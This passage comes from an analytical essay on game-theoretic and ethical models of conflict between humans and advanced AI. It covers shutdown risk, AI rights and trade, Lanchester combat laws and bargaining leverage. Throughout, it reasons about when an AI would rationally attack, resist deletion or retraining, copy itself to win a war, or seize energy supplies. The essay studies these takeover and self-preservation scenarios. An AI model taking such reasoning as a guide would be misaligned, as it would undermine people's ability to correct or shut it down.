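The theorem also requires common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's incentives, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Yet Saklakov also argues that checking whether an advanced AI's Δ is negative may be computationally intractable. If he is right, people would have to act on a guess. Suppose a peaceful partnership is worth 10 to them, an early shutdown 4 and a takeover −100. They should trust the AI only if they put the chance of betrayal below about 5.5%. Uncertainty alone therefore does not restore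 peace. A modest suspicion could still lead people to shut down an AI that has no wish to fight, and Saklakov accepts that people must be able to see that an AI is aligned.

More seriously, he holds the shutdown risk fixed while the humans change their minds. If people who trust the AI never shut it down, then p is zero and the formula gives Δ = −(C + 1). The AI then loses by fighting, however patient it is, and peace is an equilibrium, because the AI's only motive for fighting in this model is the chance that people will shut it down.

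If the AI would lose 20 steps of reward by taking over, a deal is possible in which people keep the option of shutdown but reduce its risk from 1% to about 0.27% per step. The commitment problem arises again here, because people who promise this today can change their minds tomorrow, and the AI knows this. The theorem is best read as applying to people who can't make such a promise believable.

### When control makes the danger worse

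In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2023) argues that writers on AI risk have concentrated on an AI that pursues its assigned goal in some disastrous, unforeseen way. He says they have neglected an AI that deliberately tries to eliminate people because it sees them as a threat to its existence. If humans and an AI were each vulnerable to the other, an all-out war could follow. The search for ways to control an AI might then cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

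In Saklakov's formula, tighter control can provoke an AI to attack if it doesn't lower the AI's chance of success enough. Suppose a free takeover attempt has a 90% chance of success and the shutdown risk is 0.1% per step. The attempt is worth 0.9 × 99 = 89.1 to the AI and submission is worth 91, so it submits. Now people tighten control and the shutdown risk rises to 1%, which lowers the value of submission to 50.25. If the new measures cut the AI's chance of success only to 80%, an attempt is worth 79.2 and the AI attacks. If they cut it to 50%, an attempt is worth 49.5 and the AI still submits.

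Control measures can therefore make an AI more likely to attack if they threaten it even when it behaves well, or less likely if they would defeat an attack. Most real measures do some of both. Totschnig claims only that control is *potentially* counterproductive, and the arithmetic supports that claim.

### Present law as a prisoner's dilemma

In Saklakov's model, the AI's only goal is to keep running. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) adds competition for resources and attributes much of the danger to property law. Under present law, an AI belongs to its developer, who may delete, retrain or confine it at will. The AI can't make an enforceable contract, keep what it earns or sue anyone who damages it.

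Suppose an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, and the owner could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The owner has a strong reason to replace it. If the AI resists, the police and the courts will side with the owner, so the AI has reason to fear everyone who would help the owner, possibly all of humanity. The owner gets the benefit of the replacement, but most of the risk of retaliation falls on other people.

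The payoffs in their model are those in the first section's prisoner's dilemma table, multiplied by 1,000. A lone attacker gets 5,000, compared with 3,000 for each side in mutual peace, and mutual attack is again the only equilibrium. Threats of punishment don't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

The result depends on a lone attack being worth more than peace. If a lone attacker got 2,900 instead of 5,000, peace would be an equilibrium under the same property law. Salib and Goldstein assume that attacking is easier than defending and that the winner can put the loser's resources to good use. They acknowledge that other games might fit, including one in which each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. They choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to fix. Choosing the hardest case is a sensible way to test a remedy,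 but it isn't evidence that humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Their definition of attack is also very wide on the human side, where it includes shutting an AI down, retraining it and controlling it completely. Software companies routinely retire old products, but under the model, retiring a misaligned AI is a move in a conflict where everything is at stake. Like Goldstein's article on war, the model applies only to AIs of roughly human-level power, since the owner of a weaker AI would simply win.

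### Why a right not to be harmed would change little

Salib and Goldstein test whether ending the threat of deletion would prevent conflict by giving AIs a right not to be destroyed or needlessly reprogrammed. People may still make them work nearly all the time for human ends. Humans now choose between exploiting AIs and leaving them alone, and AIs choose between obeying and attacking. The humans' payoff is listed first.

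| | AIs obey | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans exploit AIs** | 3,500, 1,500 | 1,000, 1,000 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |

With these numbers the right produces peace, but only as long as humans keep exploiting the AIs. Exploited AIs get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so they obey, and humans get more by exploiting them than by leaving them alone. If humans left the AIs alone, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking.

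This peace is also fragile, because a modest fall in the profits of aggression would make it impossible. The 3,500 and 1,500 in the table are the lone attacker's 5,000 divided between the two sides. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead, giving AIs the more than 1,000 they need to make obedience worthwhile would leave humans with less than 2,999. Humans would then rather leave the AIs alone, and AIs that are left alone will attack. The arrangement works only if a lone attack is worth more than 4,000.

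The other weakness is that AIs may not trust humans to keep this right in place. Everything it gives AIs comes out of what humans could otherwise extract from them, so the more generous the right, the more humans gain by abolishing it. If AIs expect abolition, they are back in the original game and will attack first. An AI that is growing stronger has a further reason for doubt, because humans may want to attack while they still can.

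### Deals large and small

Salib and Goldstein reject the idea of a treaty in which each side promises not to destroy the other. If one side broke the treaty and won, there would be no court left to hear the case, and perhaps nobody left to bring it. Neither side can make a binding promise not to capture the institutions that would enforce the treaty.

They propose much smaller bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing power to use for its own purposes. Without a contract, such an exchange is a small prisoner's dilemma, in which a side that takes what it was promised and gives nothing in return gets 5, instead of the 3 it would get from an honest exchange. If a court awards damages, the cheat gets only 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word.

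For this to work, AIs need the right to make contracts, to own property and to sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights, although they aren't human and their goals often conflict with those of the people they deal with. Unlike a right not to be harmed, a right to trade can leave both sides better off, which gives people a selfish reason to respect it.

An attacker could seize 5,000 once, while trade can bring each side 3 every round. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained 5,001 from trade. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peaceful trade can then be worth more than any attack.

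They leave out discounting and say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more rounds. This is wrong for any AI that is impatient enough. With Saklakov's discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of gains of 3 is worth only 3/0.01 = 300 today, so no number of rounds can match the 5,000 prize for attacking. Trade beats attack when the gain per round is larger than (1 − γ) times the prize, where γ is the discount factor. With gains of 3, γ would have to be above 0.9994. At 0.99, each round would have to bring more than 50.

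How demanding a discount factor of 0.9994 is depends on how often the two sides trade. If a round is a day, the AI has to value a reward a year away at at least about 80% of one today, which doesn't require extraordinary patience. If a round is a year, it can discount by no more than 0.06% a year, and few investors are that patient. The condition would be far easier to meet in a large economy with millions of contracts a day than in an occasional exchange of favours.

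Fear of attack has the same effect as impatience. Suppose an AI doesn't discount future gains at all but thinks that people have a 0.1% chance of attacking it in any round. It can expect about 1,000 rounds of trade, worth 3,000 in total, so it does better by launching an attack worth 5,000. This is the same shutdown risk as in Saklakov's model. Contracts can make peace more valuable to an AI only if it expects to survive long enough to benefit from them.

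Another generous assumption in the model is that an attacker's total payoff is 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if it lost all its earlier earnings from trade. In a worked example in the appendix, an attack is worth 10 and each round of trade adds 4, so three rounds of trade (12) are worth more than an attack. But if an attacker kept its earlier earnings, an attack in the third round would bring 8 + 10 = 18. Both sides would plan to attack at the end, and the peace would unravel from the last round back to the first. The main argument still holds because it assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. The prospect of future trade then deters an attack, regardless of past earnings.

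### Peace becomes possible but not certain

Even if trade is worth more than 5,000, war remains an equilibrium. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 that way and nothing if it waits. Salib and Goldstein accept this and call the new game a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate.

Peace then requires less trust the more the trade is worth. If it is worth 5,100 to each side, each needs to be about 91% sure that the other will keep the peace. At 6,000 the figure is 50%, and at 10,000 it is about 17%. A trading relationship only slightly better than conquest would therefore be dangerous.

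This is also their answer to people who think the law can't restrain parties this powerful. If a peaceful equilibrium exists, a public grant of rights can serve as a focal point and show AIs that people intend to play it. They would grant the rights early, to AIs still too weak to threaten anyone. People could safely exploit such AIs, so trading with them fairly would mean giving up a gain, which would make it a believable sign of good faith. The sign would work better if AIs expected the same treatment to continue once they became a threat, but no early grant can guarantee that.

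Salib and Goldstein cite research on humans as evidence that trade promotes peace. One review counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. The first two findings could arise because peaceful neighbours find it easier to trade. The experiment avoids that problem, but it measured votes rather than violence. None of this research involves a trading partner that can copy itself or whose abilities might double in a few months.

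### Shutdown, courts and wages

One objection is that rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous AI. The proposal invites this objection because a right to sue for damage is little use to an AI that anyone may delete. Salib and Goldstein reply that if AIs did something truly frightening, such as trying and failing to take over, people would unite against them, and their legal rights would not prevent this. They add that people would have granted these rights for the sake of human safety, so overriding them for the same reason would be less serious than overriding a human's rights.

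This is a plausible prediction about people, but it weakens the rest of the argument. The authors reject the right not to be harmed partly because people could take it away, yet they reassure the reader that people could take away contract rights too. An AI that expects to lose everything because another AI has behaved badly still faces a substantial risk of being shut down, however honestly it trades.

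A better approach might be to keep a shutdown switch but use it only against an AI that attacks. Salib and Goldstein favour an imperfect switch, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. Either would make attacking less attractive without threatening an AI that keeps the peace. But it would be difficult to persuade AIs that nobody will press the switch on suspicion alone.

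Courts can make an AI honour a contract for a vaccine only as long as the AI loses more by defying them than by complying. Salib and Goldstein argue that property helps with enforcement, because an AI that owns something can be fined. In exchange for rights, they would also impose duties, such as reporting how it uses its computing power and not making itself more capable without human oversight. The penalty for breaching a duty would depend on how much the breach helped the AI gain power, even if the breach had harmed nobody yet.

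They would withhold any right to self-improvement, unlimited copying or full privacy for the same reason. They make no strong prediction about votes for AIs, and are more cautious than Goldstein is in his article on war. This system looks workable while AIs depend on human courts and markets, but the courts would have to detect that an AI was gaining power before it moved beyond their reach.

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have work to sell even if AIs did every job better. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can pay to hire someone who is worse than you at everything. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need a full hour and charge $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

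An AI whose scarcest resource is computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers for the same reason, since people don't need those chips to live. If its scarcest resource is energy, the argument fails, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein admit that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. Whether trade protects people would then depend on which resource runs short first, which nobody can know in advance. Even when hiring people is profitable, the principle shows only that it is more profitable than leaving them idle, not that it is more profitable than taking their land and power stations. In Mohseni's model, the gains from trade also eventually vanish.

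AIs might also grow rich enough through trade to buy what they need to win a war. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could increase the danger in this way, if they turned a moderately powerful AI into one that no longer needed or feared people. They still expect rights to reduce the risk overall, because in their model war is practically certain without rights, and if rights did not prevent it, they could only delay it.

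That conclusion depends heavily on how likely war would be without rights for AIs. Suppose that humans would have a 50% chance of losing a war fought now, but would certainly lose one fought after AIs had grown rich, and that rights cut the chance of war to 20%. If war was certain without rights, granting them reduces the chance of human defeat from 50% to 20%. If the chance of war without rights was only 30%, granting them raises the chance of defeat from 15% to 20%.

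## How unequal fighting power changes the conflict

The comparison between a war now and a war after AIs had grown rich assumed that the AIs would go from an even match to certain victory. Whether that could happen depends on how many fighters each side has and how well they fight. A side's fighting efficiency is the average loss each of its units inflicts in a given time. If ten machines disable twenty enemy units a day, their efficiency is 2 per day.

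### Lanchester's two laws

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how two forces wear each other down. Modeling Commons' *Lanchester Combat Model* includes versions for aimed fire and area fire.

With aimed fire, every unit picks a target and shoots at it. Suppose there are H humans with efficiency a and S synthetics with efficiency b. The humans lose b × S units a day and the synthetics lose a × H. It follows that bS² − aH² stays constant during the battle, so each side's strength is its efficiency multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is called the square law. Numbers count twice because each extra unit adds to its side's fire and gives the enemy one more target to destroy.

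If 1,000 synthetics fight 3,000 humans whose efficiency is 1, the humans' strength is 3,000² = 9 million, so the synthetics need nine times the humans' efficiency to draw. At sixteen times the humans' efficiency, the synthetics' strength is 16 million. They have 7 million left when the last human unit falls, so √(7,000,000/16), or about 660, of them survive.

With area fire, units shell a region without seeing whom they hit. A larger force is then easier to hit, which cancels part of the benefit of numbers. Under this linear law, bS − aH stays constant, so a force outnumbered three to one needs only three times the efficiency for a draw.

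| Synthetics' efficiency (humans' = 1) | Survivors under the square law | Survivors under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,828 humans | 2,000 humans |
| 3 | 2,449 humans | none (draw) |
| 9 | none (draw) | 667 synthetics |
| 16 | 661 synthetics | 812 synthetics |
| 100 | 954 synthetics | 970 synthetics |
| 900 | 995 synthetics | 997 synthetics |

Under the square law, doubling a force's size increases its strength as much as quadrupling its efficiency. Synthetics that could copy themselves onto spare hardware might therefore gain more from copying than from better weapons, until the hardware ran out. Keeping the enemy divided also helps. If the synthetics could fight the 3,000 humans one group of 1,000 at a time, they would need only three times the humans' efficiency to draw, because the three groups would take a total of 3 million from their strength instead of 9 million.

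The laws also make the result very sensitive to small changes when the two sides are close to a draw. If the humans believe that the synthetics are eight times as efficient, they expect to win with 1,000 units left. If the synthetics believe that the figure is ten, they expect to win with about 316 left. A fairly small disagreement about efficiency therefore leads both sides to expect victory, and this kind of information failure can rule out a deal.

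Real battles fit Lanchester's laws only loosely. The best-known success is J. H. Engel's *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954), which used the square law to match daily American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945 closely. Engel got this match by treating each Japanese soldier, fighting from tunnels and bunkers, as about five times as effective as an American. But he chose the effectiveness values afterwards to fit the losses, and he had no daily figures for the Japanese. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes used daily data for both sides of two much larger battles in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), and found that none of the basic laws fitted particularly well.

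That is not surprising, since the equations leave out that armies retreat, surrender, receive reinforcements and hide behind hills. A conflict fought with malware or engineered diseases would fit the equations even less well. The laws are useful for showing how quality trades against numbers, but not for predicting who would win a war between humans and synthetics.

### Cheaper attacks, earlier attacks and fewer deaths

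An attacker loses fewer units as its superiority grows. Under the square law, the synthetics in the example lose 339 of their 1,000 units at sixteen times the humans' efficiency, 46 at a hundred times and 5 at nine hundred times. At nine hundred times, the threat of losses, which might deter an evenly matched attacker, has almost disappeared.

Even when the stronger side would lose little by fighting, war is not necessarily likely, because that side can also get most of what it wants through a deal. Suppose that synthetics were certain to win and would lose only 1% of the prize by fighting. They would refuse any deal that gave them less than 99%, but humans, who would otherwise lose everything, would prefer even the last 1% to war. A deal is therefore possible, though it is terrible for the humans. The two sides could easily fail to reach it, because humans who think they have even a 2% chance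 of winning may hold out for more than the synthetics will give.

The side that is losing its lead has a reason to strike early. Suppose the synthetics start with the same efficiency as the humans and double it every year. If the 3,000 humans attack at once, they win with 172 losses. If they wait two years, they win with 764 losses, and if they wait three, with 2,000. If they wait four years, they lose the war. This reason for preventive war is strongest while the declining side can still win, and humans who had already fallen far behind would not have it.

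Superiority can also save lives, because a force in little danger can take its time, choose its targets and accept surrenders. *The Paradox of Power* (2019), an article in the Houston Law Review, argues that the wars of modern liberal democracies kill far fewer people than past wars did, although modern weapons could kill far more. It attributes this partly to advanced militaries holding back against much weaker enemies, who could not have forced them to.

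But a strong side can also use its advantage to protect itself. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO relied on high-altitude bombing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that it killed more civilians this way than it would have by flying lower and sending in ground troops. Some of the dead were ethnic Albanians, the people NATO had gone to war to protect.

Synthetics might find restraint easier in one respect, because a machine with a backup copy risks little by trying to capture someone instead of shooting from a distance. Whether it would try depends on its goals, which don't depend on how efficiently it fights.

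### Killing without risk

The legal scholar Paul Kahn has argued that a side strong enough to fight without danger loses its usual moral permission to kill. In law, soldiers who kill enemy soldiers in battle are not murderers, whichever side is in the right. This immunity is called the combatant's privilege. Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015) says it is "the willingness to die that creates the license to kill", because the soldiers threaten each other and so each fights in a kind of self-defence.

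If one side can kill from a distance and the other can't hit back, that basis is missing. Kahn calls this the paradox of riskless warfare. Every army tries to keep its soldiers safe, but the better it succeeds, the weaker its justification for killing. He concludes that a side with such an advantage should act as police do. According to Simpson's *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry* (2015), an army may bomb a barracks full of enemy soldiers who are threatening nobody at that moment, while police may use force only against people they reasonably suspect of wrongdoing and may kill only to stop an imminent threat to someone's life.

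*#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing*, The Strategy Bridge's review of Renic's book, reports his claim that the three main accounts of just war all assume that both sides run some risk. Simpson also cites the philosopher Jai Galliott, who argues that a far stronger state can rarely call war its last resort because it usually has other ways to right a wrong.

Simpson doubts that policing is the answer. If the stronger side is the aggressor, it has no right to use force at all, and calling it the police is perverse. Even if it is defending itself, policing may expose it to danger again, when the reason for policing was that it faced none. Suppose hostile fighters have gathered in a camp near the border but haven't attacked. Police would have to wait for the attack or go in and arrest people who are ready to fight to the death. Simpson expects either choice to cause more deaths than a quick military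 strike. He adds that soldiers with enhanced bodies might be able to make such arrests safely, in which case Kahn's conclusion would apply after all. The same would be true of very capable synthetics.

A more basic reply is that killing can be justified even when the killer is in no danger. A police marksman who shoots a hostage-taker from a distant rooftop is perfectly safe, but few people think that makes the shot wrong. The danger to the hostage justifies it. The same reasoning would justify a drone pilot killing to stop a massacre, but not killing soldiers asleep in a barracks merely because they wear the enemy's uniform. Simpson argues that even if only people fighting for an unjust cause may be killed, killing them stops being justified once they pose too little threat.

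Kahn's argument would limit what the stronger side may do, whether that side is human or synthetic. If synthetics could defeat humans without risk to themselves, they could not excuse killing humans on the grounds that killing happens in war. The same limit would apply to humans who could easily defeat a group of synthetics, if destroying a synthetic is morally like killing. The argument does not show that the stronger side would respect this limit.

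### When the weaker side has won

Stronger powers have often lost. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), the political scientist Andrew Mack explained this by what each side has at stake. The weaker side is fighting to survive, while a great power fighting far from home has many other concerns. The great power's public therefore tires of the war, and its government gives up even though its army is undefeated. Mack's leading example was the American war in Vietnam.

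Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) examines nearly 200 unequal wars fought between 1800 and 1998. He multiplied each side's armed forces by its population, then halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its other commitments. He counted a war as unequal if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. The weaker side won about three in ten of these wars. Its share of victories rose from roughly one in eight in the first half of the nineteenth century to just over half after 1950.

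He thought strategy explained more than stakes did. When both sides fought conventional battles, or both avoided them, the stronger side won about three-quarters of the time. When one side sought conventional battle and the other avoided it, for instance by guerrilla warfare, the weaker side won more than 60% of the time. Guerrillas drag the war out, which gives the stronger side time to lose the political will to fight, as Mack described.

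This record is a poor guide to a war between humans and far superior synthetics. The inequality in these wars was mostly modest. A war would count as unequal if one state had a little over three times its enemy's population and three times its soldiers, because multiplying the two ratios gives about ten. The soldiers on both sides were also human, with similar speed and intelligence.

Weaker sides that won usually did so by outlasting an enemy that could go home. Synthetics that wanted the land or energy people were using would have nowhere else to go, and they might have no public to grow tired of the war. Guerrillas also hide among civilians, which protects them only if the enemy is reluctant to kill civilians or needs them alive. Arreguín-Toft counts deliberate attacks on civilians, like guerrilla warfare, as a way of avoiding conventional battle, and the strong side usually wins when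 both sides avoid it.

The data also have a selection effect, because groups that expected to be crushed often gave in without fighting and so were never counted. A weak side probably has a better chance of success in a war it chose to fight than in one forced on it.

The record may be more relevant to an early conflict in which synthetics were the weaker side. They might survive by scattering copies of themselves and, like guerrillas, avoiding open confrontation, while people argued about whether hunting them down was worth the disruption. But people who thought their own survival was at stake would be slower to give up than a great power fighting abroad.

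### What keeps a weaker humanity well off

The record of wars covers only cases in which somebody fought, but Mohseni asks what humans would get from a peaceful deal with an AI far more capable than they are. His answer depends on two kinds of human leverage: what the AI loses if humans stop working with it, and what humans can destroy if bargaining fails.

In his model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Before AI, humans had all of it. AI makes the resources humans use more productive, so humans can reach their old standard of living with less. If productivity rises fourfold, they need a quarter of the unit. If it rises by a factor of s, they need 1/s.

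Write θ for the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. Write γ for the damage humans could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most that the AI could produce. An AI that cares nothing for humans will agree to leave them better off than before only if

1/s < (1 − θ) + γ

The right-hand side is the total of the two kinds of leverage. Suppose productivity has risen fourfold, so the left-hand side is 0.25, and humans can do no damage. If the AI would keep 60% of its productivity without them, their help is worth 0.4 and a good deal is possible. If it would keep 80%, their help is worth 0.2 and no such deal exists. The ability to destroy a tenth of the AI's output would raise their leverage to 0.3 and make a good deal possible again. Once the AI needs nothing from humans, a good deal is possible only if they can destroy more than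 a quarter of its output.

The AI's capability, meaning how much it can produce from each unit of resources, affects the damage term even though it doesn't appear in the formula. If humans can destroy 10 units of output, an AI that produces 100 units loses 10%, while one that produces 1,000 loses only 1%. Unless humans' ability to do damage grows as fast as the AI's output, that ability matters less each year. The threat of damage is also an uneasy basis for peace, because an AI that gains nothing from humans but could lose output to them has a reason to disarm them.

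Leverage makes a good deal possible for humans but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose the AI could produce nothing without humans, but humans would keep only half their old standard of living if talks failed. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer just enough to match that reduced standard of living, slightly under a tenth of the resources, as long as this kept people able to work. Humans would accept, though they would have been better off if AI had never existed. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions and found that a deal good for both sides was possible in 62% of them, but that an AI with no concern for humans agreed to one in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not forecasts.

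Leverage over the AI also differs between groups of people. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had if bargaining failed. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control the AI's computing supply. Even with no goodwill from the AI, they stay above their old standard of living until it is more than 90% independent. Everyone else needs a good deal of goodwill to stay above theirs by the time it is 50% independent. People could therefore do well on average even if most of them did badly.

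### How much an independent AI must care

When humans have no leverage left, they do well only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni measures this alignment by the weight α that the AI gives to human welfare compared with its own goal, where 0 means no concern for humans and 1 means it cares only about their welfare. The table shows the alignment required as the AI's capability rises, again assuming that humans need a quarter of the resources.

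| AI's capability | Least alignment under any form of bargaining | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The required figure rises because a more capable AI gives up more of what it wants by leaving humans a quarter. The exact numbers mean little because they depend on how one measures human welfare and the AI's goal on a common scale, but the figure rises towards 1 whichever scale is used.

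It does depend on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. The premise is that as the AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit, relative to what that unit is worth to humans who are just back at their old standard of living. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would fit this premise, but one that only wanted to prove a particular theorem would not. When Mohseni removed the premise from his tests, none of the cases needed an alignment above 0.9, compared with about 42% when he kept it.

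The premise could also fail because humans come to need fewer resources to be satisfied. If the productivity of resources in human hands rose in step with the AI's capability, the figures in the table would stay at 0.28 and 0.40. Mohseni replies that people will always need some land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce those amounts only so far. This is plausible for very large increases in capability but less persuasive for the next few increases, when people might still have plenty of room to live better on less.

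Even a well-aligned population of AIs might not stay aligned. If AIs spread faster when they keep more resources, an AI that leaves nothing for humans has an advantage over one that leaves them a quarter of its resources. To cancel that advantage, the expected penalty for leaving nothing must be at least a quarter of the AI's resources. If monitors confiscate half the resources of every offender they catch, they have to catch at least half the offenders.

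In the bad outcomes of Mohseni's model, the two sides reach an agreement, keep it and destroy nothing, yet humans are still worse off than they were before AI. He gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers collapsed without a war once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them. His model is therefore evidence that humans have reason to fear superior synthetics, but it does not predict war or show that the two must fight.

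Humans who expect such a peace might turn to violence beforehand. In Mohseni's version of the commitment problem, people can halt the development of more capable AI before they lose their leverage. In one worked example, they do so at a loss to both sides in 65% of the cases he tried if the AI doesn't care about them, and in 86% if its alignment is 0.8. Partial goodwill makes these halts more common because it gives people a better deal in the present and so more to lose. The wasteful halts disappear only when the AI's alignment passes about 0.995. A halt could become a war if the AI were able to resist.

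### Would an AI that doesn't need humans leave them alone?

Matthew Barnett took a more hopeful view in the discussion below his forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), which argued for giving AIs legal rights. As people lose influence, he wrote, harming them becomes easier for AIs but also less important. Few people today have any reason to attack hunter-gatherers, who don't stand in their way, but they would have one if hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments.

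Barnett expected someone to object that humans might be more like wild animals, which people kill unintentionally when they clear a forest. He saw three differences. Humans can negotiate agreements. AIs might develop norms against harming less capable agents, because each of them could one day be weaker than its successors. And people might enhance themselves enough to keep up.

A critic of Barnett argued that AIs could extort more and more from humans, because war would become steadily less risky for AIs while humans would have less to offer. The terms would worsen until the "deal" was a painless death in return for not resisting, which is formally still a bargain that both sides prefer to war. Barnett replied that he doubted such threats would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would make the whole economy so much larger, but he admitted that he had not fully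 defended this view.

Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's argument. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything that people have, people keep their standard of living. But even without attacking, an AI with insatiable goals could hurt people by outbidding them for the land, energy and materials it would want. Mohseni also agrees that a satiable AI would have little reason to harm people who care only about consumption. But if people also want to be able to correct the AI, it has to care about them to some extent before it will accept correction.

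The hunter-gatherer example supports Mohseni more than Barnett. Farmers and colonial states had little need for hunter-gatherers and, for the most part, little to fear from them, but took most of their land anyway, often by force. Most of those who remain undisturbed live in deserts, dense forests or the Arctic, where others wanted the land less. They were protected because others had little interest in what they had, a condition that Mohseni's premise removes.

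Barnett's argument also does not rule out a period when humans are too weak to deter an attack but still strong enough to be worth attacking. In the short run, he thinks, AIs would not do something like releasing a pandemic, because humans would still control much of the physical world and could retaliate. In the long run, he thinks humans would no longer be an obstacle. The length of any period in between would depend on how quickly human power declined.

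### Humans and ants

If the gap in fighting power became large enough, the conflict would no longer be a war. Goldstein excludes such cases from his theory because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting, as when people step on an ant-hill. The stronger side then has no reason to bargain, so a model of bargaining does not apply.

Lanchester's square law shows how this might happen. Suppose that each human unit disables one enemy every hundred days. If each of the 1,000 synthetics is sixteen times as effective, they need about 24 days to defeat the 3,000 humans. If each is nine hundred times as effective, they need eight hours and lose five units. Eight hours of one-sided destruction is hardly the sustained violence that a war requires, and it is difficult to call the losers a party to it.

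This objection counts against the claim that humans and synthetics must go to war, because it describes a future in which they never do, though that future could be worse than war. It also limits what the models in the last two sections can show, because their deals, threats and focal points matter only while each side can hurt or help the other enough to affect its decisions.

The comparison with ants leaves out how the gap in power would arise. Ants did not build people and never had a chance to decide how powerful people should become. Humans own the data centres in which AI systems run and can still decide how fast to develop them, so before any AI became far more powerful than humans, there would be a period in which humans could stop it or reach an agreement with it. The bargaining models would apply for most of that period if it lasted decades, but if it lasted a few months, they might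 be of little use even if they described the relationship correctly.

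## Whether a group may be judged by the standards it applied to others

A being powerful enough to treat humans the way humans treat ants might claim a right to do so, on the grounds that humans chose that rule themselves. People who make this claim, or fear that a machine will make it, often confuse four different ideas.

Suppose, as in the first section's example, that people destroy any machine they suspect of being dangerous, and that synthetics later suspect people of the same. The moral claim is that people who acted on this rule cannot complain when synthetics apply it to them. The predictive claim is that synthetics will apply it, because they will copy how humans treat weaker beings. The strategic claim is that people can protect themselves by treating synthetics well now, because synthetics will treat them well in return. The legal claim is that once one side breaks the rules of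 war, the other no longer has to keep them.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. For instance, synthetics might learn cruelty from people without having any right to be cruel.

### The golden rule between unequals

In *On Master and Slave*, a letter from the AD 60s, the Roman philosopher Seneca summed up his advice to slave owners as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." He reminded them that men of high birth had ended up as shepherds and caretakers after the massacres of an earlier civil war, though he did not ask them to free anybody. Another translation of the letter, *Seneca on the Treatment of Slaves* (2018), brings out the threat in this advice by saying that whatever you think you may do to your slave, your own master may do to you.

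Seneca imagines a reader objecting, "But I have no master!" He answers that the reader may yet get one, as Croesus and Plato did. This gives anyone who might lose power a good reason for caution, but it gives no reason to someone who is sure of keeping it. To bind that person too, the rule has to mean that you may do to the weak only what you could accept if you were weak yourself, whether or not you ever will be.

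The same rule turns up in early writing about intelligent machines. In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected machines more intelligent than humans within about thirty years, and suggested that readers wondering how people would fare consider the different ways humans relate to animals. In the symposium version of the essay, he credited the mathematician I. J. Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which is Seneca's advice in almost the same words. Vinge could not find where Good had said it and asked his readers for help, so the attribution rests on his memory of hearing about it in the 1960s.

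Good's own essay *The Chief Entities* (1980), a revision of a 1969 article, is much less hopeful. In it, he imagined people finding robots on the back of the moon. If the robots seemed dangerous to human colonists, he thought, people would be tempted to destroy most of them and keep a few for research. They would feel less guilty if they believed the robots were not conscious, but they might do it even if they believed otherwise. He expected fear of retaliation to count for more than ethics in dealings between worlds, at least until humans reached "cosmic maturity".

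The golden rule, "do unto others as you would have them do unto you", was probably not meant to govern how humans treat pigs or how synthetics treat humans. *The Golden Rule*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that "others" long meant relevant others, such as members of one's own class, occupation or family. It argues that many of the rule's supposed faults appear only when philosophers apply it beyond small groups of peers. A peer you mistreat today can often mistreat you tomorrow. A pig can't retaliate, so anyone who wants to apply the rule to pigs, or wants a synthetic to apply it to people, needs some other reason to follow it.

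The rule also becomes harder to apply as the two sides become less alike. Kowalik, in *The Golden Rule as It Ought to Be*, points out that one being can imagine itself in another's position only to the extent that they are the same kind of thing. A synthetic with good backups might not mind being switched off for a year. If it asked only what it would want for itself, it might see nothing wrong with keeping a person unconscious for a year. The rule works better if each side asks how it would want a stronger being to decide. Most people would want that being to find out what humans need rather than guess from its own needs. By the same rule, people owe that effort to animals and to any synthetics that have interests.

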